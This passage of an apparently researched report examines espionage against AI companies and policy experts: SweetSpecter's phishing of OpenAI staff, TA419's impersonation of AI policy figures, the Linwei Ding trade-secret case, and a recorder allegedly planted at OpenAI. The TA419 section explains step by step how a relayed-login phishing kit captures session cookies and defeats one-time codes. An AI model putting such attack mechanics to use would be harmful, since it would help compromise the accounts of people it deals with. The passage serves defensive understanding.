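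Proofpoint had no stronger evidence, and Talos later assessed with medium confidence only that the operators spoke Chinese. Their use of a tool based on freely available code adds little evidence about who they were.

The targets are more persuasive evidence of a state link. A group that targets this many foreign ministries is probably collecting political intelligence, and governments are the main customers for that. Talos noted that the interest in Uzbekistan's foreign ministry fitted the scope of Chinese intelligence work abroad. However, many governments would want to read the mail of India's foreign ministry, and the decoy about a cryptocurrency doesn't obviously fit diplomatic espionage. In the AI campaign, a Chinese company could have wanted OpenAI's secrets as much as the Chinese government did. Proofpoint thought the attackers were probably after non-public information about generative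 AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

Other accounts were less careful. The Kazakh authorities wrote in February 2024 that Talos had concluded that a government-backed group presumably created SugarGh0st, which goes beyond Talos's November report. In May, Axios referred to "a Chinese-speaking hacking group", although Talos still had only low confidence that the group spoke Chinese. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based", a claim about where its members are, and the web version of its case study, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), described the activity as "China-linked". These descriptions mean different things, though they are easy to read as synonyms.

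When OpenAI published its report, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) noted China's usual denials and its accusation that others were organizing smear campaigns.

On the public evidence, SweetSpecter's members probably spoke Chinese and may well have worked for the Chinese state. Nothing published shows who employed them or who asked them for information about AI.

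### The timing of the emails

Proofpoint noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of May 8, 2024, about American efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI. It suggested a possible motive: if Chinese organizations lost legal access to the technology, hackers aligned with China might target people who had it. Dark Reading described the campaign as coming after such reports, which suggests more strongly than Proofpoint did that the news prompted it.

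This particular story is unlikely to have prompted the attack, because Proofpoint first observed the malicious files on May 8, the day the story appeared. The group would have had to read the news, choose fewer than 10 people, invent a complaint, prepare a matching decoy and send the emails within hours.

Some of the preparation was older. Cisco Talos found that the campaign's control domain had existed since March, and it saw computers looking up the domain until April 21. The copy of SugarGh0st that Proofpoint examined contained the number 2024.2. Proofpoint called this a version number, but it may stand for February 2024, because Talos had found that SugarGh0st sends its operators a campaign code made up of a month and a year.

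None of these dates show when the group decided to target AI experts. It may have set up the domain for other victims and chosen OpenAI's staff later. But even a decision made in early May would probably have come before the Reuters story.

The story also described preliminary plans, not a ban. According to the version in the Taipei Times (2024), the US Department of Commerce was considering limits on exports of closed AI models, whose developers keep the software and training data private, but was far from finalizing a proposal. If the rule used the computing threshold then under discussion, it would probably have covered only models that companies had not yet released. At the time, American companies could sell their closed models to almost anyone without government oversight.

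Proofpoint's broader idea is still reasonable, even without what Reuters published on May 8. The United States had spent the previous two years restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers had a reason to want American methods for getting more out of the chips they had. ChatGPT's success was another reason to be curious about OpenAI.

### Sightings since 2024

No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe new activity by SneakyChef or UNK_SweetSpecter. Talos last saw computers looking up the group's older control domain in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI's October report was about emails from that May.

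The group may have disbanded, but it did not stop when Talos exposed it in November 2023. It kept using one of the domains Talos had published and sent out new SugarGh0st samples for months. It also had SpiceRAT by 2024. If it has since changed its malware and servers, security firms may be tracking it under another name without realizing it is the same group. They could also have missed it altogether because its campaigns were so small.

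Unit 42's September 2025 report on the users of malware it calls SweetSpecter could be mistaken for a later sighting of the group SweetSpecter. Unit 42 gave the malware's users the permanent name Phantom Taurus and said they were still active and had begun collecting material from databases as well as email. It described targets in government and telecommunications in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and did not mention any AI companies.

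The other is OpenAI (2025), which describes ChatGPT users who worked on phishing messages and whose activity fitted Chinese intelligence needs. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI linked them to groups that Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch and the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388, not to SweetSpecter. Proofpoint also uses a separate name, TA419, for the group that impersonated AI policy figures in 2026.

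## TA419's impersonation of AI policy figures in 2026

On October 1, 2026, Proofpoint described a group it calls TA419, which had been writing to American AI policy experts under the names of prominent people in their field to get the logins to their Microsoft accounts. The group targeted fewer than 10 people, as SweetSpecter had in 2024, but these targets worked at think tanks, universities and law firms rather than at an AI lab.

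TA419 had been trying to steal passwords from staff of think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). Nobody had reported on the group publicly before.

### The names it used

In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. Markovic (2026) reported in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* that the subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models. Its use by the US military was highly controversial at the time, so an analyst could easily have believed that Anthropic wanted outside opinions on it.

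From July 8, the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office. It then switched to Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Some of the July emails invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for contributions to a report on AI export controls and supply chains, supposedly for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

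These choices made the approach plausible because policy experts often get invitations to sit on committees and comment on drafts, and most welcome them. A former official is also easier to imitate than a serving one, because nobody expects her to write from a government address. The hackers did not need access to Parker's own email account, and there is no sign that they had it.

Anthropic's only known involvement is that someone used an employee's name. In *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, Greig (2026) describes recipients who worked for universities, think tanks and law firms, but the headline and first sentence include AI companies among the targets, which makes Anthropic's limited role easy to miss.

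### From a polite email to an open account

The first email contained no malicious link, so a mail filter had very little to detect, and the group could learn who was willing to talk. The group sent a link only to people who replied, so few outsiders would have come across the page it led to.

The shortened link, which promised more information, led first to a domain the group controlled. That domain displayed a fake loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, while a check from the internet company Cloudflare ran in the background. The check distinguishes people from automated programs, so it can also keep a security firm's scanners from reaching the next page. The visitor then arrived at a second domain and saw what looked like a OneDrive folder of documents. Clicking on a document opened a Microsoft login window.

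TA419 created that window with Frameless BitB, a free tool that draws a fake browser window inside a web page. The fake window can have its own address bar showing Microsoft's address, which may reassure a visitor who checks it. The real address bar, at the top of the browser, still shows the attackers' domain.

Older phishing pages simply collected whatever people typed. This one passed it on to Microsoft immediately, a method security firms call "adversary in the middle" and which one could also call relayed-login phishing. It works roughly like this:

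1. The victim types a password into the false window, and the attackers' server forwards it to Microsoft.
2. Microsoft finds that the password is correct and asks for a one-time code.
3. The victim enters the code, and the server forwards that too.
4. Microsoft accepts the login and sends back a session cookie, a small piece of data that lets a browser stay logged in.
5. The server keeps the cookie. The attackers can now load it into their own browser and open the account without a password or another code.

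TA419 had added its own module to the free tool. The module gave the hackers a live view of the session and showed how far the victim had got. It also accepted Microsoft's "Keep me signed in" prompt for the victim, so that the stolen session would last longer.

### Why a one-time code does not help and a passkey does

Two-step login protects people whose password has leaked, because a thief may have the password but not the phone that receives the code. In a relayed login, the account's owner has the phone and types in a valid code, which confirms that the owner is taking part but not which website the owner is looking at. Markovic noted that the login would also pass conditional access checks, the extra rules an employer can set for who may sign in and under what circumstances.

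Proofpoint advised organizations to adopt login methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key that a phone, computer or password manager stores for one website. To log in, the device uses the key to answer a challenge from the site, but only at the web address for which the owner created the key. The browser would have found no passkey for the address of TA419's page, regardless of what the drawn window displayed. The owner also has no code to give away by mistake.

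If an account still accepts a password and a code instead of a passkey, an attacker can collect those through a false page, so an employer has to turn off the weaker methods. Passkeys can also serve as bait, and Microsoft (2026) traced a set of intrusions into cloud accounts to deceptive messages about them. A passkey would have done little against SugarGh0st, the trojan in SweetSpecter's emails, because an attacker who controls the victim's computer can wait until the victim has logged in.

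In the same intrusions, after the first unusual sign-in, the intruders registered their own login methods, downloaded files from OneDrive and SharePoint, and collected email automatically. Login methods registered this way can outlast the stolen session. In a separate case, Microsoft watched a group called Storm-2755 keep stolen sessions alive by signing in about every 30 minutes until defenders revoked the sessions. Where the group had not secured another way in, the sessions stopped working after around 30 days.

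### The recipients and the result

Proofpoint would not name the people TA419 had written to. It told Reuters only that they worked for a handful of organizations and included "experts working on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy".

Reuters independently identified one of the targets, Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* reports that Engler received an email that seemed to come from Parker and invited him "to join a new AI policy project". He thought it "felt slightly, nebulously off", checked with others in the field and realized he was dealing with an impostor. Parker told Reuters she knew of two people, including Engler, who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

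Someone felt uneasy about this email and exposed it by asking colleagues a few questions. AI policy is a small field in which many people know each other, so an impostor can easily work out whose invitation will be welcome. But the invitation is also easy to check, and a phone call to Parker would have been enough in this case. Proofpoint advised likely targets to treat unexpected approaches about their subject as a possible first step in an attack, and to confirm them through another channel.

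TA419 is not publicly known to have compromised any accounts. Otto (2026) pointed out in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that Proofpoint's report did not state whether the hackers had succeeded. Some of the coverage could leave a different impression. Mascellino wrote that after the login "TA419 walks away with the session cookies", which describes what the phishing kit does when it works. Markovic wrote more carefully that the group had designed the kit to capture the cookies.

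TA419 targeted a few AI policy experts and reached at least Engler, but there is no public evidence that it got into an account or stole anything. That is only mildly reassuring, because a firm that protects email can see only an invitation arrive and perhaps a reply go out. The traces of a relayed login are in the account's sign-in records, which Microsoft and the victim's employer hold. The hackers had also been sending such emails for well over a year and had improved their tools, which they probably would not have done if nobody had ever entered a password.

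### How firm is the link to China?

Engler and Parker confirm that the emails existed, but all accounts of who sent them rely on Proofpoint. Proofpoint called the group "China-aligned" based on its malware, servers and targets, which are not equally strong evidence.

The malware evidence is the hardest to assess. The 2026 emails to AI experts led to a login page, not an infected file, so the malware evidence presumably comes from the group's other operations.

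TA419's servers and domains are more useful for recognizing the group than for identifying its country. Proofpoint analyst Mark Kelly wrote in the company's report that TA419 consistently hides its servers behind Cloudflare's network, usually registers its domains through the registrar NameSilo, and favors domain names that resemble those of file-sharing services. An analyst who sees all of these habits together may well be looking at TA419 again, but many legitimate businesses and other criminals also use Cloudflare and NameSilo.

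The phishing method isn't evidence of state involvement either. *PROOFPOINT IMPERSONATION* (2025), a warning from the University of California, San Francisco to its staff and students, describes a criminal service that rents out tools for stealing Microsoft 365 passwords and cookies and getting past two-step login. The service's customers had been posing as Proofpoint.

The choice of targets is the best evidence linking TA419 to China. The group wrote to American experts on AI export controls and registered domains that imitated the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and the World Economic Forum. Other domains imitated the office of Japan's defense minister and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, which handles Japan's unofficial relations with Taiwan. Several governments would want to read some of these targets' correspondence, but it is hard to think of one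 other than China's that would want to read all of it.

As with SweetSpecter, though, the targets do not show who employs the hackers. *Tall Tales*, by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes hackers in another case whose phishing served the Chinese government's interests and who probably only broke into email accounts. Citizen Lab thought this might reflect a contract with a civilian company, with other groups doing the surveillance and harassment that followed. TA419 may be an intelligence unit or a contractor of this sort.

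As Otto noted, Proofpoint's report did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. But Markovic's headline called the hackers "Chinese spies", and Greig's first sentence called them "government-backed", though it qualified their actions with "allegedly". The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Proofpoint gave TA419 a numbered name, which it never gave the cluster behind the SugarGh0st emails. This suggests that its analysts are fairly sure they are following one established group, though they could be sure of that without knowing who pays it.

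### Policy or technology?

Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". It thought the emails probably supported Chinese efforts to learn how American AI policy and regulation were developing, while the two countries were in dispute over export controls and distillation.

This is a fairly good inference from who received the emails, but nobody has shown what TA419 took or looked for. An expert on AI regulation at a law firm is very unlikely to have model weights or training code, but may well have drafts of proposed rules, notes from meetings with officials, and a good idea of which proposals will fail. A few weeks' warning of a new export control could be very valuable to a government whose companies depend on imported chips, because the companies could place their orders before the control took effect.

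The subjects of the emails are limited evidence of what TA419 wanted, because phishers choose subjects their targets are likely to respond to. An invitation to discuss export controls would appeal to an export control expert even if the sender wanted something else from the account.

The word "alone" is also consistent with a second purpose. People who study AI policy correspond with people who work at AI labs, so their mailboxes contain some information that labs shared in confidence. A real think tank account would also be very useful for writing to a lab's researchers. Nobody has reported that TA419 tried this.

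Engler told Reuters that he could not speculate about why anyone would want to hack him. Parker told Reuters that Chinese involvement made sense given the competition over AI, and that it was "not surprising" that someone would try to learn about people's policy plans, "if that indeed was what the objective was".

Proofpoint regarded the interest in AI as an extension of TA419's earlier work on defense, national security, energy and foreign policy, and expected the group to keep impersonating real experts. Like SweetSpecter, TA419 appears to have recently added AI to a long list of political targets.

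### TA415 and the trade experts of 2025

A year before the emails in Parker's name, another hacking group, which Proofpoint calls TA415, used much the same approach on experts in a related field. In July 2025, the group posed as the US-China Business Council, a trade association, and invited people to a closed-door briefing on US relations with Taiwan and China. In several further campaigns that July and August, it posed as John Moolenaar, the member of Congress who chaired the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

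The recipients worked in the US government, at think tanks and at academic institutions, and most specialized in trade, economic policy or relations with China. According to The Hacker News (2025), the hackers used a remote-access feature in Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. Unlike TA419, which targeted accounts, TA415 targeted computers. The tool had a similar advantage to a relayed login, because in both cases much of what a defender sees is a genuine Microsoft product working as designed.

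TA415 is a much better-known group. *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics tied to US-China trade* (Paganini, 2025) lists it as one of 16 other names for APT41, which several security firms have followed separately. Paganini wrote that the group had "possible ties to the government", while The Hacker News called the hackers state-sponsored. The Moolenaar emails have a second source, since a House committee also said in 2025 that Chinese state-linked hackers had impersonated him.

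Proofpoint's researchers found the timing notable. SecurityBrief Australia quoted them as writing that the reasons for a change of targets are "frequently opaque" but that such changes suggest new instructions. TA415 had turned to trade experts during complicated economic negotiations between the United States and China. The same reasoning could apply to TA419, which wrote about Claude and the military while that subject was in the news. But a group can also follow the news without instructions, because a topical email is more likely to get an answer.

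No description of TA415's targets mentions AI, but the campaign makes Proofpoint's reading of TA419 more plausible. If China-linked hackers were already approaching outside experts to learn about American trade policy, it would be natural for others to do the same for AI policy once chip export controls had made the two subjects overlap.

### Other groups that write to scholars

The day before Proofpoint's report came out, Cisco Talos published a report on a much larger campaign. Greig covered both reports together. Talos discovered the campaign in March 2026 while investigating spear phishing of academics, think tanks and civil society groups in Taiwan that work on policy. It identified 16 organizations in eight countries that the hackers had affected or targeted between September 2025 and July 2026, including government bodies in India, the Philippines and Pakistan. The decoys included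 news about the Trump administration, legislative documents and invitations that copied real events.

The hackers in that campaign did gain entry, and Talos counted about 350 compromised machines. Malware called Antino let them look around those machines, transfer files and keep their access. Greig described the hackers as Chinese and state-backed and reported that they aimed to gather intelligence. The targets were mainly governments, and Greig reported no connection between the campaign and AI.

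Iranian and North Korean hackers have approached scholars in similar ways for years. Paul Hastings, an American law firm that wrote a guide for companies after the Moolenaar emails, described an Iran-aligned group, TA453 or Charming Kitten, whose members routinely pose as journalists or scholars to get information from foreign policy experts. They sometimes bring several invented people into one conversation. A North Korean group, Kimsuky, has posed as reporters seeking comment from think tanks and academics, and used the passwords it collected for further espionage.

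These Iranian and North Korean cases concern foreign policy experts and academics in general, so they are not evidence of an interest in AI. But academics answer strangers' requests for interviews, reviews and panel talks as part of their job. AI researchers receive the same requests, so a group that already knows how to write them would mostly need a new topic to target them.

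## The Google engineer charged with taking AI files to China

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google in California, had access to the company's AI secrets through his job. From May 2022 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a private account, and while still at Google he became involved with two Chinese companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August and in September sentenced him for the thefts.

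The theft is much better documented than anything SweetSpecter or TA419 did. Prosecutors also had to prove in court that the theft was meant to benefit China's government, but failed to do so.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in its data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He copied the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

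Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three were about tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs itself, and covered the chips' main components, the machines built from them and the software that manages them. Two covered the machines Google builds around GPUs bought from another company, and the software for those machines. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that speeds up data transfer between computers. Together, the files described how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer that can train large AI models.

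None of the categories covers model weights. The files also would not have given anyone a working supercomputer, since a thief would still have had to get the chips made. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) noted that some of the chip blueprints were meant to make Google less dependent on Nvidia. Chinese companies have an even stronger reason to want that independence, because US export controls keep them from buying Nvidia's best chips.

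Reports differ on how much Ding took, mostly because they count different things. The first charges involved more than 500 files, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and the later charges involved more than 1,000. The government eventually put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. After the verdict, the Justice Department cited more than 2,000 pages, a figure that apparently covers only the material that contained trade secrets.

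### Two companies in China

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023 and met investors there to raise money for Rongshu.

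By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He got Zhisuan into a startup program run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm, and gave a MiraclePlus affiliate a 7% stake in return for funding. That November he pitched Zhisuan at MiraclePlus's Demo Day in Beijing, a presentation that The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) called the most important of his life. A few days later he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

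Ding did not tell Google about either company. The indictment does not describe him giving any of the files to either company or to a Chinese official.

### How Google noticed

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected the upload. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. On December 8 he signed a statement saying that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed any non-public information from his job. He did not mention the earlier uploads.

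According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. By then he had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing event as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Its investigators also saw footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before his flight.

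Google's monitoring detected the December uploads within six days, but it had missed nearly a year of earlier ones. Google found those only after it heard about the engineer's pitch.

### What prosecutors must prove

At first the case was about commercial theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed that March, contained four counts of trade-secret theft and none of espionage, and a senior department official accused Ding of secretly trying to go into business with Chinese competitors. In February 2025, a superseding indictment replaced the first and broadened the charges to both theft and economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets.

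| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who would benefit | The defendant meant to benefit anyone other than the owner | The defendant intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, would benefit |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant knew and intended that the theft would injure the owner | Prosecutors need not prove this |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
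| Result for Ding | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts, then acquitted by the judge |

A business can count as a "body" of a foreign government. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, which federal courts in California use, includes any organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages. A thief who intends to benefit a state-owned company can therefore commit economic espionage without having any contact with a spy.

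Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. He also argued, PYMNTS reported, that the law requires someone to have disclosed the secrets to a government. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025 because the statute contains neither requirement. His reading fits the text, but Ding's has some support. The Ninth Circuit, quoting earlier appeal decisions, advises judges to use its jury instruction when there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated.

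Chhabria let the charges stand but already had doubts about them. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In his June ruling he called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, Law360 reported.

### The evidence of benefit to China

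Prosecutors drew their evidence of intent largely from Zhisuan's documents. A presentation for potential investors cited a 2017 plan in which China's State Council, the country's chief administrative authority, called for high-performance computing infrastructure. It also quoted Chinese rules on generative AI that encourage independent innovation in algorithms and chips.

In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai. Such programs offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and other rewards for bringing their knowledge to China. In his application, Ding promised that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal memo from December listed government agencies and universities among Zhisuan's intended customers. At trial, prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled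 entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

The policy quotations are weak evidence, because founders in any country tell investors that the government supports their industry. The planned work for state-controlled entities is much stronger evidence, because those entities could qualify as bodies of a foreign government under the law.

Ding's lawyers disputed that the files were trade secrets. In her opening statement, defense lawyer Lora Krsulich accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's employee rules into criminal laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She told the jurors they were not there to decide whether Ding had been a bad employee. The jurors took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese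 Firm* (2026).

### Why the espionage convictions fell

The charges covered thefts up to April 17, 2023, but the evidence of Ding's plans involving the Chinese state dated from that September onward. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to conclude from what Ding did months later that he had this intent in April, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

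Prosecutors responded that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023, when he was courting the Chinese state, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria thought the theft was complete by April, and told prosecutors that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with "a few sentences".

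Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on August 20, 2026, and upheld the theft convictions. His reasons, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), included finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

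A government arguably also benefits when it buys a service built on stolen designs, whatever the seller's motive. Prosecutors might have had a better case if they had charged the December download separately and made that argument. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) pointed to another weakness, that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. The judge had described Ding's conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

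### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported an additional fine of $2,500, while Business Today reported $25,000. Ding was appealing his conviction as of October 19, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

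That day the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the MiraclePlus management company, two of its funds and a company that one of the funds owned. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes a law that requires sanctions on certain foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of US trade secrets. As described there, the law did not require the government to show that the Chinese state was involved. The article mentions the jury's espionage verdict, which Chhabria had overturned two months earlier.

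### Directed by a state, or attracted by one

"State-linked" can mean that a government directed a theft, by choosing the target and instructing or paying the thief. It can also mean that someone stole a technology in the hope of getting the grants, salaries or contracts a government offers for it, even though no official asked for the theft.

There is no public evidence that the Chinese government directed Ding. State incentives fit the case better, since he applied for a state reward and hoped for state customers, but he started copying files more than a year before he is known to have done either. The earliest known offer came from Rongshu, whose staff had no known connection to the government. State incentives clearly affected how Ding promoted Zhisuan, but there is no proof that they led him to take the files.

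Some descriptions of the case confuse these meanings. After the verdict, the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", which prosecutors did not have to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that the espionage convictions were overturned because prosecutors never proved he was working for China, which the law did not require them to prove either.

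The difference also affects how a company can catch an insider. An employee recruited by an intelligence service may leave a trail of contacts and payments, but one who hopes for a state grant may have no dealings with any government until after the theft. To catch the second kind, the company would do better to watch for unusual copying and undisclosed outside jobs.

### Other prosecutions

The FBI called the Ding verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. No other US prosecution since 2023 appears to have reached a verdict on whether someone stole AI technology to benefit a foreign state. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer in a separate case. They have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, but over exports of restricted hardware to China rather than theft of secrets.

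Economic espionage has been hard to prove in older technologies too. Midpage's *United States v. Hanjuan Jin* (2012) summarizes a similar case, in which an engineer downloaded thousands of Motorola documents while preparing to travel to China, where she had sought work. The judge found that she had stolen trade secrets but not that she intended to benefit the Chinese government. Even the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua was acquitted in the federal district where Ding was charged, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*.

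Prosecutors sometimes succeed, as when Walter Liew received a 15-year sentence for economic espionage in 2014. But in July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group. In *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the law firm Sidley noted that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result and that the government can use economic measures instead. The government did so three months later, when it sanctioned Zhisuan and its investors.

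## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who worked at OpenAI as an engineer. Prosecutors charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

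Most attention has focused on Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the United States after the arrest. They have not charged Alfozan with working for any government. Vince Chhabria, the judge who overturned Linwei Ding's espionage convictions, will preside over the trial.

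### How OpenAI traced the recorder

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the allegations in the FBI's criminal complaint. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as an engineer on a product team. According to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there.

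OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder around September 28 and hidden it in toilet paper. The device was about the size of a thumb, had a microphone, and could connect to a camera, according to *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

The company said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and where it came from, and had identified the employee who planted it. It did not explain how the models helped. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September. The room had no camera at the time, so there is presumably no footage of anyone installing the recorder.

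OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The FBI alleges that on October 5 the camera filmed Alfozan, who was not supposed to be in the room, coming in and checking behind the television.

He allegedly left a bag in a different room the same day. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder similar to the first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). If that is accurate, the bag may be the strongest evidence against him, because it connects him to a recorder rather than only placing him in a corridor.

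The FBI also cites two sets of AI queries. For about a month until September 16, Alfozan allegedly used an AI productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. An employee could have ordinary reasons for asking about any of these.

The other queries are harder to explain innocently. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes an allegation that Alfozan used his wife's account with an unnamed chatbot to research how to "build a continuous audio recorder". He allegedly also asked how to make it start when someone spoke, listen live through a browser, and encrypt the memory card. Because the account was his wife's, prosecutors will have to persuade a jury that he typed the queries.

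OpenAI said it had evidence that the employee meant to hide more recorders in sensitive parts of its offices. It has not published the evidence, though the second recorder would fit such a plan. The company referred the matter to the FBI and fired Alfozan. *Mand mistænkt for at ville aflytte OpenAI skal forblive anholdt* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., dates both the dismissal and the arrest to October 9.

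### What the recorder may have captured

It is not publicly known whether the recorder captured any meetings. Its stored data was encrypted, and Reuters reported in October that the data was inaccessible. By the dates in the complaint, the device was in place for at most about two days, although some accounts reported "several days".

It is also unclear whether the recorder could transmit sound. If it could, as the alleged question about live listening suggests, someone might have heard the meetings without retrieving it. If it only saved sound to a memory card, OpenAI probably stopped those recordings from getting out when it removed the device. The alleged visit of October 5 fits both possibilities, since a person might look behind the television to collect a card or to find out why the sound had stopped.

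Prosecutors could apparently win without decrypting anything, because the charge covers "endeavoring to use" a device as well as using one. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Those are the assets people worry about most, but the statement did not cover conversations, research notes or business plans. In late November, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported that prosecutors also alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, because these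 may have been other kinds of files. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing them.

### What a microphone can hear

According to the complaint, people in this room often discussed unpublished research, product plans, OpenAI's technical progress and its dealings with governments and other companies. Prosecutors said those present typically included company leaders, government officials and other executives.

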